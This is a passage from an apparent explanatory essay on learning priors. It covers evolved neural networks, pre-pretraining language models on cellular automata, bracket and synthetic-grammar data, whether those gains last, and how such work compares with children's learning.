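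One task was to link things with their attributes, such as a canary with flying and singing. A network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148 passes through the data to learn the task, while a network that had not evolved needed 1,597. The evolved networks did not perform well before this training, so they had inherited the ability to learn faster rather than the answers.

Evolution used about 40 million passes, 100 for each of the 100 networks in a generation, to save a later learner about 1,450. This imbalance doesn't make the method a worse model of nature, because in nature every descendant benefits from the same inheritance.

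The journal *eLife*, which published the study, judged it useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer found the mechanism implausible because each offspring inherits every connection strength, which is more information than a genome can hold. The reviewer also noted that the networks evolved on the same task they later learned, whereas evolution prepares an animal for many tasks. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether selection can make a network quicker at learning something new.

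The reviewer also asked for a comparison with networks that went through repeated training and random changes without selection, because it is unclear how much selection contributes. The other reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery, since researchers had combined evolution with learning in similar ways since the 1980s. That reviewer also suspected that the generations had only pushed the network's internal states for different items further apart, which would make any later sorting easier without giving the network any knowledge of what birds or fish have in common.

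### Training on artificial data before text

Researchers can write assumptions by hand for small games because the rules are known, but nobody has a complete list of what a child assumes about language. Several groups have therefore added a stage called pre-pretraining, in which they train language models on artificial sequences before text. They hope the models will develop tendencies that also suit text.

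In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moving patterns on a grid. Each cell has one of ten values, and a rule determines its next value from its current value and those of its neighbors. The researchers picked a new rule at random for each sequence, so a model could predict the next pattern only by working out the rule from earlier patterns. This may be good practice for reading, where a model also has to use earlier text to infer what is likely to follow.

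Models that started this way usually finished their text training with 4 to 6% lower perplexity. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Results on reasoning tests were mixed. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data closer to language. Its generator, MP-STRUCT, produces the grammatical skeletons of sentences without any words. The skeletons show how phrases combine, how a verb agrees with its subject, and how a phrase can move to the front, as "what" does in a question. Chomsky and his followers attribute these operations to an inborn grammar. Models trained first on the skeletons needed 29% fewer steps to reach a given loss on English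 text. But training first on matching brackets of many kinds, which isn't specific to language, saved just as many steps. MP-STRUCT did not improve scores on BLiMP, the grammar test used in the BabyLM contest.

Training on the skeletons did have one effect that training on brackets lacked. It made English harder for models to learn when every text ran backwards, while models trained on brackets learned both versions about equally well. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro wanted to test for this kind of resistance to languages that no human community speaks. But none of the models had trouble with an artificial rule that places a marker exactly four words after the verb, although linguists consider such counting rules impossible in human grammar.

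In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models first on different kinds of artificial and natural sequences, then on equal amounts of English, Dutch and Chinese. Piano music, artificial grammars and one kind of cellular automaton helped most. Protein sequences helped a little, but so did random numbers, so some of the benefit may come from moving the network away from an unhelpful starting point. The researchers expected the greatest improvement on tests of syntax, but no kind of data raised those scores by more than two percentage points. Extra training on English Wikipedia helped much more than any of the substitutes.

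*Learning to Learn a Language* went further by training a model on no text at all. Each training sequence comes from a new random system of 8 to 32 linked variables, which produces one byte at a time. After training, the model's weights stay fixed, and it receives real text only as input. Training is thus analogous to evolution, and reading the input to childhood. As the model reads Wikipedia in a language new to it, its predictions improve steadily. With no information about the text, its prediction loss would be eight bits per byte. After a million bytes, the loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte in the six languages tested.

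A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, which Patel's child would hear in six days. The model can predict text quite well after so little English because it was already trained on 150 billion artificial tokens. Its predictions are still worse than those of modern language models, and predicting Wikipedia text doesn't by itself show that the model understands it.

| Study | Parameters | Artificial or other non-text data | Text | Result |
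|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 400 million to 3 billion | 164 million tokens | 4 to 98 billion tokens | Same perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast |
| Mita and colleagues | 1 billion | About 16 million tokens | About 0.8 billion tokens | Same loss in 29% fewer steps |
| Veitsman and colleagues | About 100 million | Music, grammars, automata or proteins | BabyLM text in three languages | Same loss with about 40% fewer tokens, at best |
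| *Learning to Learn a Language* | 300 million | 150 billion tokens | Up to 1 million bytes, in the input only | 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte |

### Whether the head start lasts

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that some of these gains depend on how researchers set the network's starting parameters. They repeated one of Lee's experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text, and got a similar result, 5.4% lower perplexity. Then they changed the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This improved the ordinary model by 9%, more than the cellular automata had. When both methods used this change, their results were indistinguishable.

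Stern and colleagues next tried several ways of setting the starting parameters and compared the best results for each method. Cellular automata and brackets both helped a 336-million-parameter model when it had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a child hears. At a billion tokens, they helped only with less suitable starting parameters. The savings that Mita and colleagues found with 0.8 billion tokens may therefore partly reflect their starting parameters, though Stern and colleagues did not test MP-STRUCT itself.

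These gains came from extra computing on top of the text training. When every method had the same total computing budget, pre-pretraining never gave lower loss on text. This was true of a model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens, and also when the researchers allowed only 100 million tokens of text. In that case, training on the same text again worked better than using any of the computing on artificial data. An equal budget is the right test for a developer choosing how to spend money, but it seems too strict for a comparison with people, since evolution doesn't use up any of a child's own learning time.

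Stern and colleagues also found that the models started to lose the skills they had learned from the artificial data as soon as text training began. Mixing a little artificial data into every batch prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

Losing a skill doesn't prove that the underlying prior is gone. A person who gives up chess may forget her openings but remain good at planning. Stern and colleagues consider this objection and point to models trained first on computer code and then on ordinary text. Ordinary text shares many words with code, so the later training still covered much of the vocabulary, yet the models got worse at predicting code. This makes it more likely that they lost something general, but it isn't decisive, because code also has conventions that ordinary text doesn't reinforce.

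Evolution has an advantage over pre-pretraining because a gene that affects how connections change keeps acting throughout life. If a prior exists only in a network's initial weights, training can change it from the first batch of text. Building the prior into the network's layout or learning rule would protect it, but the designer would first have to know what the prior is. A convolutional network's preference for repeated patterns, for example, is built into its layout and survives any amount of training.

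### How much of the gap these priors close

The language experiments close very little of the gap. At best they reduce the amount of text needed by 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold, while the gap is at least 50,000-fold. Closing it would take about 23 separate 1.6-fold improvements whose effects multiply. Most of the savings are in predicting text, and the models did not become reliably better at grammar. *Learning to Learn a Language* is harder to compare because its method needs hardly any text but does not reach the same level of skill.

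Human priors may still matter even though these priors produced only small gains, because brackets and moving grids are crude guesses at what a child might bring to language. EMPA shows that the right assumptions can help much more. It matched people in games where an ordinary learning program was often hundreds or thousands of times slower. But its designers knew in advance what kind of world it would face, and they gave it the objects already identified.

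The evidence from people is also mixed. Hiding visual cues made Dubey's players about 11 times slower, a large effect for a few changes to the graphics, but they were probably still far ahead of the program. This may mean that people also have a better learning algorithm. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that how much data a learner needs ultimately depends on its inductive biases, or priors. If priors are defined that broadly, a better algorithm counts as a better prior, and the claim that priors explain human speed is almost impossible to refute. The claim is informative only if it names particular priors, as the game experiments do.

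### Whether equal speed would mean the same cause

If a model with some artificial prior learned English from 100 million words as well as a child does, it would show that a learner can do so with that prior, and would refute the claim that no neural network can. Children could still have a different prior, because different mechanisms can produce the same learning speed.

Researchers already have two rival ways to make a machine learn quickly. EMPA represents rules explicitly, as statements in a programming language, and many psychologists have thought that people must do something similar. Griffiths and colleagues answer that neural networks can now learn new rules from a few examples without such built-in machinery. One way is meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks until it learns new ones quickly. If both methods can match people, we can't tell from their speed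 alone which of them, if either, resembles the human mind.

Details of behavior are better evidence. Tsividis and colleagues found that EMPA divided its time between useful, harmless and dangerous objects much as people did. It learned to avoid deadly objects after only a handful of encounters, whereas DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times. But people usually kept to a method that worked, while EMPA went on exploring after it had found a way to win, because it lacked the assumption that most games have only one. One could also hide the same cues from a person and a program and see whether both slow down by similar amounts.

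Even a close match would not show where the human prior came from. EMPA got its assumptions from programmers, and Midler and Vazquez's networks got theirs from selection. A person might get the same assumptions from her genes, her first months of life or both. Tsividis and colleagues list this among their unanswered questions.
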